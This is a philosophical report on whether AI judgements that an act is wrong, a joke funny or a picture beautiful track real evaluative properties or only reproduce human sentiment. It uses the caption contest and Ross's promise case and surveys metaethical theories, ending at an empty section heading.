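# Whether AI judgements of what is right, funny or beautiful track real evaluative properties

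## The question and the concepts it needs

An evaluative judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad in some way, such as that an act is wrong, a joke is funny or a picture is beautiful. AI systems now produce sentences that look just like such judgements. A user can ask a chatbot who was in the wrong in a quarrel, or which of five jokes is best, and get an answer in seconds. Most of these chatbots run on language models, which are programs that engineers train to predict text. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that people increasingly use such models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions on their own.

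When an AI system labels an act wrong, the label may reflect something about the act, or only how people talk and feel about such acts. In the second case, the label is good evidence about those people and perhaps about nothing else.

### A caption and a promise

Every week, *The New Yorker* magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to send one in. Editors pick three finalists, sometimes from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. The winning caption for a cartoon with absurdly large mugs was "Can you please pass the cow?" *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), which turned fourteen years of the contest into a test for AI models, explains why the line works. The reader has to notice that the mugs are the wrong size, then think of how much milk such a mug would take, perhaps a whole cow's worth. Another entry,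 "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", also fits the picture, but something makes the cow caption seem funnier. Suppose a user gives a model the cartoon with both captions, and the model answers that the cow caption is funnier.

The other example, about a promise, comes from the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross. In the version in the reference entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, which will produce 1,000 units of good. Ted then finds that he could produce 1,001 units by helping Belinda instead, though he has promised her nothing. The units are invented to make the gain tiny. A user asks whether Ted may help Belinda instead of Ed, and the model answers that this would be wrong.

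Common sense agrees, but ideal utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most good, appear committed to the opposite answer. They can reply that broken promises erode people's trust in each other, and that including this harm makes the total favour Ed. Ross thought this reply failed, but he did not think promises unbreakable. In *What Makes Right Actions Right* he grants that he would be justified in missing an appointment with a friend, made for some trivial purpose, if he could prevent a serious accident by doing so. The verdict on Ted therefore has to rest on more than the rule that one should keep one's promises.

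### Three readings of the same answer

One possible explanation for these two answers is that the model learned common opinions from its training text and repeats them when asked a relevant question. The magazine published the winning caption, people have written about the contest, and some of that writing may have been in the training text. The answer about Ted is even easier to explain this way, because people often write that breaking a promise is wrong.

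The model may instead be predicting what people would feel, which it could do even if nobody had written about the caption. It could have learned from many jokes, and people's reactions to them, which sorts of lines make readers laugh, and the cow line rates higher by that estimate than the insomniac line. An advertising executive can similarly predict that a slogan will appeal to other people when it doesn't appeal to her. The answer about Ted would then be a prediction that most readers would disapprove of him.

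Or the model may be detecting what makes the caption funny and the act wrong. Its answer about the cartoon would then depend on the link between a giant mug and a cow, and its answer about Ted would depend on the facts that he made Ed a promise, that Ed has not released him from it, and that he would gain almost nothing by breaking it.

Changing the case helps tell the readings apart. If someone redraws the cartoon with ordinary mugs, the cow line stops making sense, and a model that still prefers it has probably just memorised it. If someone replaces Belinda's one extra unit with a serious accident that Ted could prevent, the answer about him should reverse, but a model that merely repeats the rule about promises will give the same answer as before.

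A model that predicts people's reactions can be distinguished from one that detects wrongness when those reactions change. If readers stopped minding when a man like Ted lets his neighbour down, a model that predicts their feelings would no longer classify what Ted did as wrong. A model that detects wrongness still would, unless the act stopped being wrong when readers stopped disapproving of it. Whether that could happen depends on what sort of property wrongness is, and philosophers disagree about this.

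More than one reading can be true of the same model. A model might predict laughter from the mugs and the cow, and so detect what makes the caption funny in the course of predicting the reaction. Evidence that a model predicts people's reactions well therefore does not show that it only predicts.

The wording of a question does little to settle which reading is true. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), a paper on training models to understand these same cartoons, contains a prompt that asks which of two captions is funnier and tells the model to reason as if it were looking at the drawing, considering who is speaking, what is strange about the scene, and where the wordplay lies. The prompt can also supply the answer, and the model must then argue for that caption. The resulting prose will read like detection throughout, even though the model was given the verdict before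 it started reasoning.

### Properties, tracking and three questions

An *evaluative property* is a property that makes a thing good or bad in some way, such as being wrong, funny or beautiful. Such properties are easily confused with the features that give a thing the property. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, Antti Kauppinen says that producing the most happiness may be what makes an action right and still be something other than rightness. Similarly, the size of the mugs helps to make the caption funny, but a program would not find anything funny just by measuring mugs. An *evaluative judgement* ascribes an evaluative property to something. "Verdict" is a more cautious word for any output in evaluative terms, whether or not it expresses a judgement.

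A system *tracks* an evaluative property when its verdicts depend on whether the thing has the property, so that it is not right by accident. A program that answered "funny" to every caption would be right about every funny caption, but it would not track funniness. Philosophers have proposed different conditions for exactly what this dependence requires. By contrast, a system *reproduces sentiment* when it gives the verdict that some group tends to give or feel, whether or not that verdict is correct.

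Kauppinen notes that a shape is circular if and only if a perfect tracker of circles, in perfect conditions for tracking circles, would believe it to be circular. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a given judge is such a tracker. Saying that a perfect judge of the funny would find a caption funny is no more helpful.

With these terms in place, three questions about a verdict can be kept apart:

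- Is the verdict correct?
- Is it correct because the system is sensitive to what makes it correct?
- Is it a judgement at all?

Whether the verdict on Ted is correct depends on Ted, Ed, Belinda and morality. Nothing inside the model bears on it.

The question about sensitivity is the one about tracking, and researchers have approached it in several ways. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others, which distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if those outputs are also based on morally relevant considerations. May gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people disapprove of but usually allow when the lie is for a surprise party. The day of the week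 makes no moral difference, so a competent model's verdict should depend on whether the lie is for a party but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a more general problem, which is that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Its training text may have included the test questions or similar ones. Or the model may rely on a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers. For instance, if winning captions tended to be shorter than losing ones, a model could pick winners quite well by counting words.

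A model that responds to the case may still be responding to the wrong part of it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". The sentence is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct (as a sentence about bad manners or a reckless shortcut would), and contains the word "morally". Researchers who find a component inside the model that affects the answer cannot determine which of these three features it responds to from sentences of this kind alone.

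Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's output is a judgement. Some think that ascribing beliefs to a model is a category mistake. Others hold that the ascription is warranted if beliefs and intentions best explain the model's behaviour, and that no one needs to examine its internal workings. Millière and Buckner survey both camps and an intermediate worry that a model's answers can change with the phrasing of the prompt, which settled beliefs would not do. They also report a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that, to count as belief-like, an inner state should be accurate and consistent with the model's other such states, researchers should be able to identify it by the same method in different subject areas, and the model should use it in producing its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein think that current methods of measurement fall short of this standard.

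Evaluative judgement may require more than belief. Perhaps nobody really judges a caption funny without being able to feel amusement, though that is a separate dispute. Hietalahti (2021), in *Laughing with machines*, asks what a machine would need to have a sense of humour. A machine could lack one even if all its ratings were correct. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks the issue matters in practice because building machines that are both generally intelligent and good requires machines that make their own moral judgements.

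The three questions can have different answers. A simple detector could track a property without judging anything, and people often make sincere judgements that are wrong.

### How engineers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a large set of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. Training consists of adjusting these weights. Millière and Buckner divide training into two stages.

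In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, which software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". An algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across an immense number of examples. To write something, the finished model selects a probable next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

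This stage produces the base model, which is good at continuing a text and bad at following instructions. Given the fragment about the stolen medicine, it assigns one probability to "justified" and another to "wrong", which is already a verdict of a kind. Those probabilities come entirely from the writing it learned from.

In the second stage, engineers first train the model on selected examples of requests with good responses, which teach it the form of a conversation. They then use *preference training*. Raters, who are usually people but can be another model, rank different answers to the same request, and further training makes the model's answers more like those the raters preferred. The usual aim is for answers to be helpful, honest and harmless. For example, one draft answer about Ted might scold him in a single line, while another explains why his word to Ed matters more than one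 extra unit of good. If raters keep favouring the explanation, the model will come to produce explanations.

The *training community* is everyone who produced the texts, labels and ratings used to train a model. Nearly all of them wrote for some other purpose, without knowing that their writing would be used this way. A much smaller group of raters and example-writers contributed near the end of training. Members of the community disagree about promises, and even more about jokes, so the charge that a model merely reproduces its community's sentiments needs to specify which members' sentiments it means.

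Neither stage, as described, includes a step at which someone checks a verdict against funniness or wrongness itself. The targets are what somebody wrote and what somebody preferred. A model trained this way might still do more than repeat and predict, because the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. A model trained only to predict text, for example, may learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a closely related mistake, which is to infer from "its training rewarded predicting tokens" that "all it does is predict tokens". The outline of the training does not settle whether a model could also learn to detect wrongness.

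### Why morals, humour and art belong together

This report considers acts, jokes and paintings together because philosophers have tried to explain how we evaluate all three by human sentiment: wrongness by disapproval, funniness by amusement, and beauty by a certain kind of pleasure. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson and David Hume likened moral qualities to colours and sounds, which Hume said "are not qualities in objects, but perceptions in the mind" according to the philosophy of his day. Kauppinen points out that Hutcheson and Hume left it unclear whether such qualities exist only in the perceiver or are real powers in objects to produce responses in perceivers.

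The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* lays out three options: if it is a fact that a neighbour acted wrongly, that fact could be like a theorem about triangles, like the fact that water is H₂O, or like the fact that rotten food is disgusting. The answer matters for a machine that learned from human reactions. A vast record of what people feel looks like the right evidence if wrongness is like disgustingness, but if wrongness is like a theorem, the record is hearsay that may or may not be accurate.

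The three differ in how much agreement people expect. People expect rather little agreement about jokes, and a reader who prefers the insomniacs to the cow has not obviously made a mistake. Hessel and colleagues call disagreement over what is funny "expected and valid", and they warn against treating the editors' selections as the truth about funniness.

Moral disagreements seem different from differences in taste. Most people will think that someone who says Ted may walk away from Ed for the sake of one unit is mistaken, and he will think the same of them. Kauppinen remarks that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both understand the word "wrong" and still disagree about which acts are wrong. Neither is likely to put the disagreement down to taste. The contrast with taste has limits, since norms and customs vary between cultures. May and his co-authors count this variation among the main difficulties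 in testing a model's moral competence.

Art seems to fall somewhere between. Fingerhut and Prinz (2018) observe in *Grounding evaluative concepts* that one person can find beautiful the same sight or sound that another finds ugly, and people often let such disagreements stand. But people also argue about pictures, give reasons and sometimes change each other's minds, which would be odd if judging art were only a matter of liking it.

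This affects how to interpret a model's disagreement with people. Its judgement of how funny a caption is may differ from the majority's without being wrong, but a judgement that Ted must keep his promise to Ed when he could instead prevent a nearby accident is very probably wrong.

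## What evaluative properties might be

If everyone stopped minding broken promises, whether Ted would still do wrong by breaking one depends on what wrongness is. Philosophers answer by completing the sentence "x is wrong if and only if ...", and do the same for "funny" and "beautiful". Each answer implies something different about what an AI would have to detect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general form for theories that tie values to human responses: necessarily, x has the value if and only if a subject S would have a response R to x in circumstances C. Almost anything fits this form, including one of the entry's examples, a deliberately absurd theory on which the wrongness of an act depends on whether it would make former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the day. A serious theory has to explain why its S, R and C are the right ones. It also can't just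 name a perfect judge in perfect conditions, which would be as unhelpful as defining a circle as whatever a perfect judge of circles would call a circle.

### Moral realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Some philosophers define realism more loosely. *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa, 2006) cites a definition by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord which requires only that moral claims be literally true or false and that some of them be true. A crude subjectivist, who thinks that x is good if and only if we value x, would then count as a realist, since we do value some things. The stricter definition is more useful here because it allows moral facts to differ from a community's feelings.

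Naturalist realists identify wrongness with a property of the ordinary kind that science or everyday observation could find. A utilitarian of this sort might say:

x is wrong if and only if the agent could have produced more happiness by doing something else.

A machine would then have to estimate happiness and would not need to consider whether anyone disapproves. If the units in Ted's case are units of happiness, it would classify Ted's helping Ed as wrong.

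One objection is that wrong acts seem to have too little in common. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who asks what unites lying, stealing, hoarding, polluting, insulting, vandalising and other wrongs apart from our disapproval. A naturalist may have to accept that wrongness is a long, untidy list of alternatives. A machine can still learn an untidy pattern from enough labelled examples, but people would have to supply the labels, and the machine would have no simpler rule for correcting those labels.

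Non-naturalists think that wrongness is a property of its own kind, which no description in natural terms captures. Their definition, that x is wrong if and only if x has the further property of being wrong, is uninformative. They often add that we know of this property through some kind of intuition that does not come from the senses, and it is hard to imagine a machine equivalent. Still, two acts can hardly differ in wrongness without differing in some other way. A machine could therefore track wrongness through the ordinary facts it depends on, such as the fact that Ted made a promise and Ed did not release him from it, if the machine had some way of learning which ordinary facts matter.

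Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare the machine a realist could hope for to a microscope. If moral properties have effects, it might detect some that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It might also avoid some human distortions, such as our tendency to care less about each victim as their number grows. But it would be hard to check that the machine works. A biologist can test a microscope on objects of known size and shape, whereas we could test the machine only by comparing its answers with our other values, principles and judgements about cases, which it was supposed to improve on.

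### The dispositional theory

Many people who find realism plausible about wrongness find it odd about jokes. The *dispositional theory* seems a better fit there:

x is funny if and only if x is disposed to amuse us when we pay it the right sort of attention.

A thing can have a disposition that it never shows. A vase is fragile even if nobody drops it, and the cow caption can be funny even if a reader with toothache doesn't smile. The theory therefore allows for mistakes. People can fail to see that a joke is funny because they are having a bad day, or think an unfunny joke is funny because they are drunk.

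In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) extends the idea to values in general. On his account, a thing is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves much to settle, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, so it needs no special moral properties or special faculty for perceiving them.

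A perfect predictor of sentiment is a program that is always right about how people would respond to a thing under the conditions the theory names. Given the cow caption, it predicts amusement. If the dispositional theory is true, the caption is funny exactly when that prediction is correct. If someone redrew the cartoon with ordinary mugs, the caption would no longer amuse people, so the program would stop predicting amusement and the caption would stop being funny. The program therefore tracks funniness just by predicting what people would feel, because on this theory being funny is nothing more than being disposed to amuse people under those conditions.

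The conditions under which people respond matter a great deal, however. A model that predicts what people say about a joke, or how distracted people react to it, is predicting the wrong thing. The conditions have to be even stricter for morals. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* offers a tentative list: the person responding has all the relevant facts, has reflected until more reflection would change nothing, has normal cognitive capacities and no psychiatric disorder, and would respond the same way whether or not she knew the people involved. These conditions are meant to allow that people in whole periods of history could be wrong about slavery. A machine that predicted only slave-owners' actual sentiments would therefore fail to track wrongness, even on a dispositional theory.

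King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, doubts that anyone can state the right conditions for aesthetic responses in purely descriptive terms. This is fairly easy for colours, where normal lighting and healthy eyes will do. But recognising that a landscape is sublime seems to take someone perceptive and sensitive, and these words are already evaluative. King also describes an artwork that flatters its audience, who are disposed to appreciate it for that reason. The dispositional theory wrongly counts the work as good if it is bad, and even if it is good, the theory gives the wrong explanation, because making a work more flattering does not make it better. A similar worry arises when a chatbot praises a user's poem.

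Smith (1989) defines the conditions in terms of reason instead of psychology. An act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. A machine would have to work out what follows from such principles, not predict how people feel. Smith accepts that if no such principles are valid, every judgement that an act is right is strictly speaking false.

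### When people respond differently

Lewis's question about who "we" are matters when people respond differently. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes the problem. If a value has to elicit the response in everybody, there may be no values, since hardly anything does. If different groups each have their own values, no single set of values holds for everyone, which many people find objectionable.

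Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, accepts a version of the second result for taste. He shifts attention from the property to the person applying the concept:

a judge is correct to call x funny if and only if x would amuse that judge under favourable conditions.

A reader who laughs at the cow and a reader who laughs at the insomniacs can then both be correct, even though they rank the captions in opposite orders. Kölbel contrasts this with a concept whose correct use depends on what would please an ideal judge. That concept would give everyone the same standard, but it would weaken the link to motivation. If a film would delight me, I have a reason to see it, whereas an ideal judge's delight gives me a reason only if I resemble that judge or want to.

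On this view, the standard for a chatbot's judgement depends on whom it is speaking for. If it calls the cow caption funnier and is speaking for itself, the standard is its own amusement, and a system that is never amused could never apply the word correctly. Kölbel raises a similar difficulty about a blind person who calls a painting beautiful. One option he considers is that the person is only partly competent with the concept of visual beauty.

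If the chatbot's statement means that the user will find the caption funnier, the chatbot needs information about what the user is disposed to find funny. Kölbel allows for getting such information indirectly. Someone can judge a coffee delicious before tasting it because he knows the blend and has always liked it. A model could predict a user's amusement in the same way. But a model that perfectly predicted what amuses the community would still be wrong about a user with unusual taste.

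Another kind of expertise doesn't depend on sharing anyone's taste. Kölbel distinguishes having good taste from being able to discern the features that cause people's responses, such as the ingredients of a dish or the composition of a painting. A machine might be excellent at discerning such features, and its reports would then be useful to people with quite different tastes, as a wine merchant can help a customer whose preferences he dislikes.

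Kölbel thinks the case for treating moral judgement this way is much less clear-cut. If wrongness depended on the judge, a utilitarian who felt no disapproval of Ted and a neighbour who did could both be correct, which neither is likely to accept.

### If our feelings changed

The dispositional theory has particular trouble with cruelty. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* compares several claims about what would follow if people were different. It sounds acceptable to say that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, that lions would not be frightening if we were not disposed to fear them, and that driving through a red light would not be wrong if our conventions were different. But almost nobody accepts that torturing people for pleasure might not be wrong if our moral sentiments were different enough.

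The paper cites Neil Levy's report that children make a similar distinction. They tend to say that a boy may wear a dress to school if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is wrong even with the teacher's permission. This is indirect evidence at best, since a teacher giving permission is different from everybody's feelings changing, but the intuition about torture hardly depends on it.

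The simple dispositional theory has the unacceptable implication that torture would not be wrong if people under the right conditions no longer felt abhorrence at it, because it would then lack the disposition that makes things wrong. Lewis denies that his own theory quite implies this kind of result, but he concedes that it comes "too close for comfort". One could stipulate that feelings which approve of torture never count as apt, but this would build a moral verdict into the conditions that were supposed to explain moral verdicts.

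A common repair fixes the standard to our actual responses. Compare two versions of the theory:

- *Flexible:* x is wrong if and only if x is disposed to arouse disapproval in us.
- *Fixed:* x is wrong if and only if x is disposed to arouse disapproval in us as we actually are.

The flexible and fixed versions give the same answers about the actual world, but they differ about an imagined world where people watch torture with calm enjoyment. The flexible version classifies torture there as permissible, because it relies on how the people in that world would respond. The fixed version relies on how we would respond to what happens there, and since we are appalled by it, this version classifies the torture as wrong.

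López de Sa uses imagined cases like this to test whether a property is flexible. His example is *The Simpsons*, which he considers really funny. If our sense of humour changed so completely that the programme amused nobody, he thinks we would not want to say it was still funny. Funniness therefore seems flexible, and he thinks the same of being tasty, comfortable or cool. He wants to treat moral values this way too, but admits that many people don't share the intuition and that his arguments depend on it.

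The difference would affect whether a model should be retrained as people's responses change. Suppose that over fifty years people stop laughing at the cow caption and stop minding broken promises. If funniness is flexible, a model would need retraining on the new reactions to stay accurate about jokes. But if wrongness is fixed to the responses people have now, that retraining would make the model less accurate about wrongness than if it had been left unchanged.

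Fixing the standard to our own responses has a weakness. People whose feelings differed from ours could fix their word "wrong" to their own responses in the same way, and the theory gives no reason to think their standard worse than ours.

*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* proposes a different repair, which borrows from Stephen Yablo's discussion of the word "oval". A shape is oval if it would look egg-shaped to us. Oval shapes have a mathematical description, but it is so complicated that no mathematician would single it out except to describe what looks egg-shaped to us. Although we use our eyes to pick out these shapes, whether a shape is oval does not depend on our eyes. If our eyes changed so that eggs looked square, eggs would still be oval.

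The paper calls properties like this *response-enabled*, and suggests that wrongness is one of them:

x is wrong, in any possible world, if and only if x has some natural feature that leads people in the actual world, under suitable conditions, to judge things with that feature wrong.

Our abhorrence of torture draws our attention to the fact that it is done for pleasure and causes terrible pain. That feature makes torture wrong whether or not anyone abhors it. This view gives the same verdicts as the fixed dispositional theory about worlds where people feel differently, but it explains them differently, because it doesn't count our responses as part of what makes an act wrong.

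The paper also describes a judge who shares none of our moral sentiments but knows which features of acts make them wrong. She could work out that kicking dogs is wrong and could even decide not to do it. But her grasp of morality would depend on ours, because she would have no reason of her own to group kicking dogs with breaking promises. A machine could be in the same position. It would need human reactions to learn which features belong together, but could then look for those features directly. A second machine that kept predicting human reactions would make the same judgements until those reactions changed.

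### The fitting-attitude theory

King's objection about flattery suggests replacing "would amuse us" with "merits amusement". This gives the *fitting-attitude theory*:

x is funny if and only if amusement is a fitting response to x.

A response is fitting when it is correct for its object, as fear is for something dangerous. King counts some theories of ideal observers as versions of this theory, including one reading of Hume's account of good critics, because they describe the observers in evaluative terms such as "good sense". The theory's main advantage is that it allows nearly everyone to be wrong. A million people may laugh at a joke that does not merit it, and a system that judges the joke funny because it correctly predicts their laughter will then be wrong too. Such a system tracks funniness only to the extent that people are amused by what merits amusement.

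This theory gives up part of the dispositional theory's appeal, which was that it explained value in terms of psychology and left nothing mysterious. Fittingness is a normative notion, and King points out that the theory doesn't say what fittingness consists in. If someone reduces it to natural facts, King thinks the theory turns back into a dispositional one. If it can't be reduced, a machine has to detect something about as elusive as what the non-naturalist describes.

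The fitting-attitude theory says that a painting is beautiful because appreciation fits it. This may also get the order of explanation backwards, since it seems natural to say that appreciation fits the painting because the painting is beautiful. Defenders can reply that the painting's other features, such as its colours and composition, explain both why it is beautiful and why appreciation fits it.

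Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend a theory of this type in *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). It covers what they call the sentimental values, such as the funny, the disgusting and the shameful. A trait is shameful when it makes shame fitting, and a person with that trait may have reason to be ashamed even if he feels no shame. Yao (2024) takes "fitting" in their theory to mean that there is sufficient reason for some appropriately placed person to feel the emotion. D'Arms and Jacobson also hold that a joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh at it.

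D'Arms and Jacobson do not extend the account to moral wrongness. On an extended account, an act would be wrong if and only if guilt is a fitting response to having done it. Against this they cite Agamemnon, who in Greek myth sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet would succeed at Troy. Even if this was, all things considered, what he ought to have done, guilt still seems fitting because he betrayed his child, so guilt can be fitting where an act was not wrong. Olson (2023), in *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of the book, suggests in reply that killing Iphigenia was wrong in one respect but permissible overall, and that guilt was fitting in the same respect but not overall, so wrongness and fitting guilt would still match.

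Olson's larger complaint is that it remains unclear what fittingness is and how we find out what is fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson defend the fittingness of anger by arguing that anger belongs to a human concern that is both deep (people could hardly get rid of it) and wide (many other commitments reflect it). Olson replies that hostility to strangers might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it should spare anger and the desire for retaliation.

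*The alchemists* (2025) questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in facts about human sentiments while also treating facts about value as fundamental. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when amusement, fear or pride is fitting without referring to the response itself. If the conditions under which amusement is fitting can be stated without referring to amusement, an engineer could in principle build a detector for them. If they can't, the only way to learn what merits amusement may be to study amused people and try to work out which of them are right to be amused.

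### The wrong kind of reason

Being admirable can't just mean that there is reason to admire a thing. If a demon will torment you unless you admire him, you have an excellent reason to admire him, and if a pill would make you admire him, you should probably take it. But his threat doesn't make him admirable.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen named this difficulty the "Wrong Kind of Reasons" problem in *The strike of the demon* (2004). The problem also arises when we have reasons not to favour something valuable, as we would if the demon threatened anyone who admires a saint. A defender of the fitting-attitude theory has to separate the reasons that bear on a thing's value from those that don't, without just saying that the right reasons are the ones that make the thing valuable.

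King contrasts two reasons for admiring a tyrant. The fact that he will hurt you unless you admire him is the wrong kind of reason, while the fact that he is very loyal to his partner is the right kind, however bad he is otherwise. Similarly, employees have a reason to be amused by their boss's joke, since amusement is good for their careers, but this doesn't make the joke any funnier. A machine that tracked fittingness would have to discount reasons of the wrong kind even when nearly everyone acted on them.

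Tappolet (2011), in *Values and Emotions*, argues that the solution depends on what "appropriate" means. On the normative reading, an emotion is appropriate when one ought to feel it or has reason to. The demon is a problem for this reading because it seems that one ought to admire him. On the descriptive reading, which Tappolet prefers, an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the evaluative facts. Admiration for the demon is then inappropriate, because he isn't admirable and his threat doesn't make him so.

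On this theory, a thing is admirable if and only if admiration for it corresponds to the fact that it is admirable, which is circular. Tappolet thinks the circle is harmless if we take the theory as an account of how we come to know about values, not as a definition of them. But on that reading, a machine has much the same job as under realism. It has to find out whether the demon is admirable, and other people's admiration is at best evidence about that.

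King finds a further difficulty in art. A film can be valuable because it gives its audience an insight into their own lives. That insight is about life rather than the film, whereas amusement is directed at the joke. If I appreciate the film because doing so will give me the insight, my reason concerns what appreciation does for me, just as my reason for admiring the demon did. Yet in the film's case it seems a good reason. A detector built only to find what merits amusement, awe or pleasure could miss this kind of value.

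### Expressivism

Expressivists explain what it is for someone to *think* an act wrong, rather than what it is for the act to *be* wrong. On their view, thinking an act wrong is having an attitude such as disapproval towards it. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed the best-known versions. Kauppinen (2009) summarises both in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*.

Blackburn describes a series of increasingly demanding attitudes, from a plain preference, to a preference that others share it, to hostility towards those who don't. He thinks ethics begins somewhere along this series. Gibbard proposed in 1990 that to think an act wrong is to accept norms that make guilt or anger about it rational. In 2003, he described it as planning to feel guilt or anger about the act.

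Kauppinen argues that neither account picks out moral attitudes in particular. Someone may hate Wagner's music on aesthetic grounds and want to keep hating it without thinking it immoral. A politician caught in an affair may think he should feel guilty because guilt would help him apologise sincerely to his family, while still believing that he did nothing wrong. His reason for guilt is of the wrong kind, which is the same problem the demon raised. Kauppinen instead proposes that an attitude is moral when it typically results from imagining oneself in the position of those affected and sharing the reactions that an informed and unbiased person would have there.

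Expressivists can use the word "true", so a machine may still have something to be right about on their view. On a deflationary view of truth, saying "It is true that kicking dogs is wrong" just repeats that kicking dogs is wrong, and anyone who disapproves of kicking dogs can say both. It is then a platitude that "x is wrong" is true if and only if x is wrong.

Blackburn reads the sentence "If we had different attitudes, it would not be wrong to kick dogs" as expressing the moral view that our reaction makes kicking dogs wrong. He thinks this view is absurd and that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* objects that one could equally say that sugar, not our reaction, makes brownies sweet, even though sweetness does depend on our taste. So Blackburn still has to explain why wrongness differs from sweetness.

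On expressivist views such as Blackburn's and Gibbard's, whether a machine tracks wrongness is itself a moral question. To answer it, a person must first decide what makes acts wrong, for instance that they cause a dog pain. She can then check whether the machine's verdicts depend on such things. If the public came to approve of kicking dogs and the machine's verdict changed to match, she would say that the machine had gone wrong, and on Blackburn's view she would be expressing her disapproval. On Gibbard's later account, to accept as true the machine's verdict that an act is wrong is to share a plan for how to feel about such acts. On either view, she is not comparing the verdict with a moral fact from a neutral standpoint. A perfect predictor of the community's sentiment is therefore a good guide for her only where she endorses what the community feels.

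Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with moral words inside longer sentences, such as Frank and Klincewicz's example "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong". Someone can assert this without disapproving of stealing, so "wrong" can't simply express disapproval there. But the word has to mean the same thing in this sentence as in "stealing is wrong", or we couldn't combine the two to conclude that stealing bread is wrong.

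### Error theory

Error theorists agree with realists about what moral claims mean. They might accept that x is wrong if and only if x has an objective property that makes it forbidden whatever anyone feels, but they think nothing has such a property. On their view, the sentence "Ted would do wrong" is false whether a model produces it or Ed says it.

If no act is wrong, no machine could track wrongness, because there would be no difference between wrong acts and others for its verdicts to depend on. A program that answered "not wrong" about every act would always be correct, but only trivially, like a program that answered "not a witch" about every person. Debunking arguments are less drastic because they challenge our justification for moral beliefs but leave open whether some of those beliefs are true.

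A machine could at most copy our judgements. Frank and Klincewicz compare a machine that simulates human moral judgement to a weather model, which predicts what will follow from given conditions. They add that realists could build such a simulation too, because building one requires no view about whether the judgements it copies are correct.

### What each account would demand of a machine

In the table, a perfect predictor is a program that is always right about what the community would feel. For the dispositional theories, this means what the community would feel under each theory's conditions.

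| Account | x is funny (or wrong) if and only if ... | What a machine would have to detect | Does a perfect predictor track the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | x has a certain natural property, such as producing less happiness than an alternative | That natural property | Only as far as the community's feelings follow it |
| Non-naturalist realism | x has a further property that natural terms do not capture | The ordinary facts on which that property depends | Only as far as the community's feelings follow it |
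| Simple dispositional theory | x is disposed to produce the response in us under suitable conditions | What people would feel under those conditions | Yes |
| Dispositional theory fixed to actual responses | x is disposed to produce the response in us as we actually are | What people as they actually are would feel | Yes, until feelings change |
| Response-enabled property | x has the natural feature that our actual responses pick out | The feature, with human responses as a guide to it | Yes, until feelings change |
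| Judge-dependence (Kölbel) | x would produce the response in the person judging (this settles when the judgement is correct) | The dispositions of that particular person | Only for people who respond as the community does |
| Fitting-attitude theory, normative reading | there is reason of the right kind to have the response to x | Reasons that bear on the thing's value, and not threats or bribes | Only where the community feels what is fitting |
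| Fitting-attitude theory, descriptive reading (Tappolet) | the response to x corresponds to the evaluative facts | Those evaluative facts | Only where the community's feelings match the facts |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | x is wrong (a platitude) | Whatever the person asking takes to make acts wrong | Depends on whether the person asking endorses the community's feelings |
| Error theory | x has an objective property that nothing has | Nothing | No |

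## What it takes to track a value

Whether a perfect predictor of sentiment tracks wrongness depends on what wrongness is and on what it takes to be right other than by accident. Philosophers who study knowledge have proposed several conditions for being right in this way. They had human beliefs in mind, so applying the conditions to a program's verdicts extends their work.

### Matching and sensitivity

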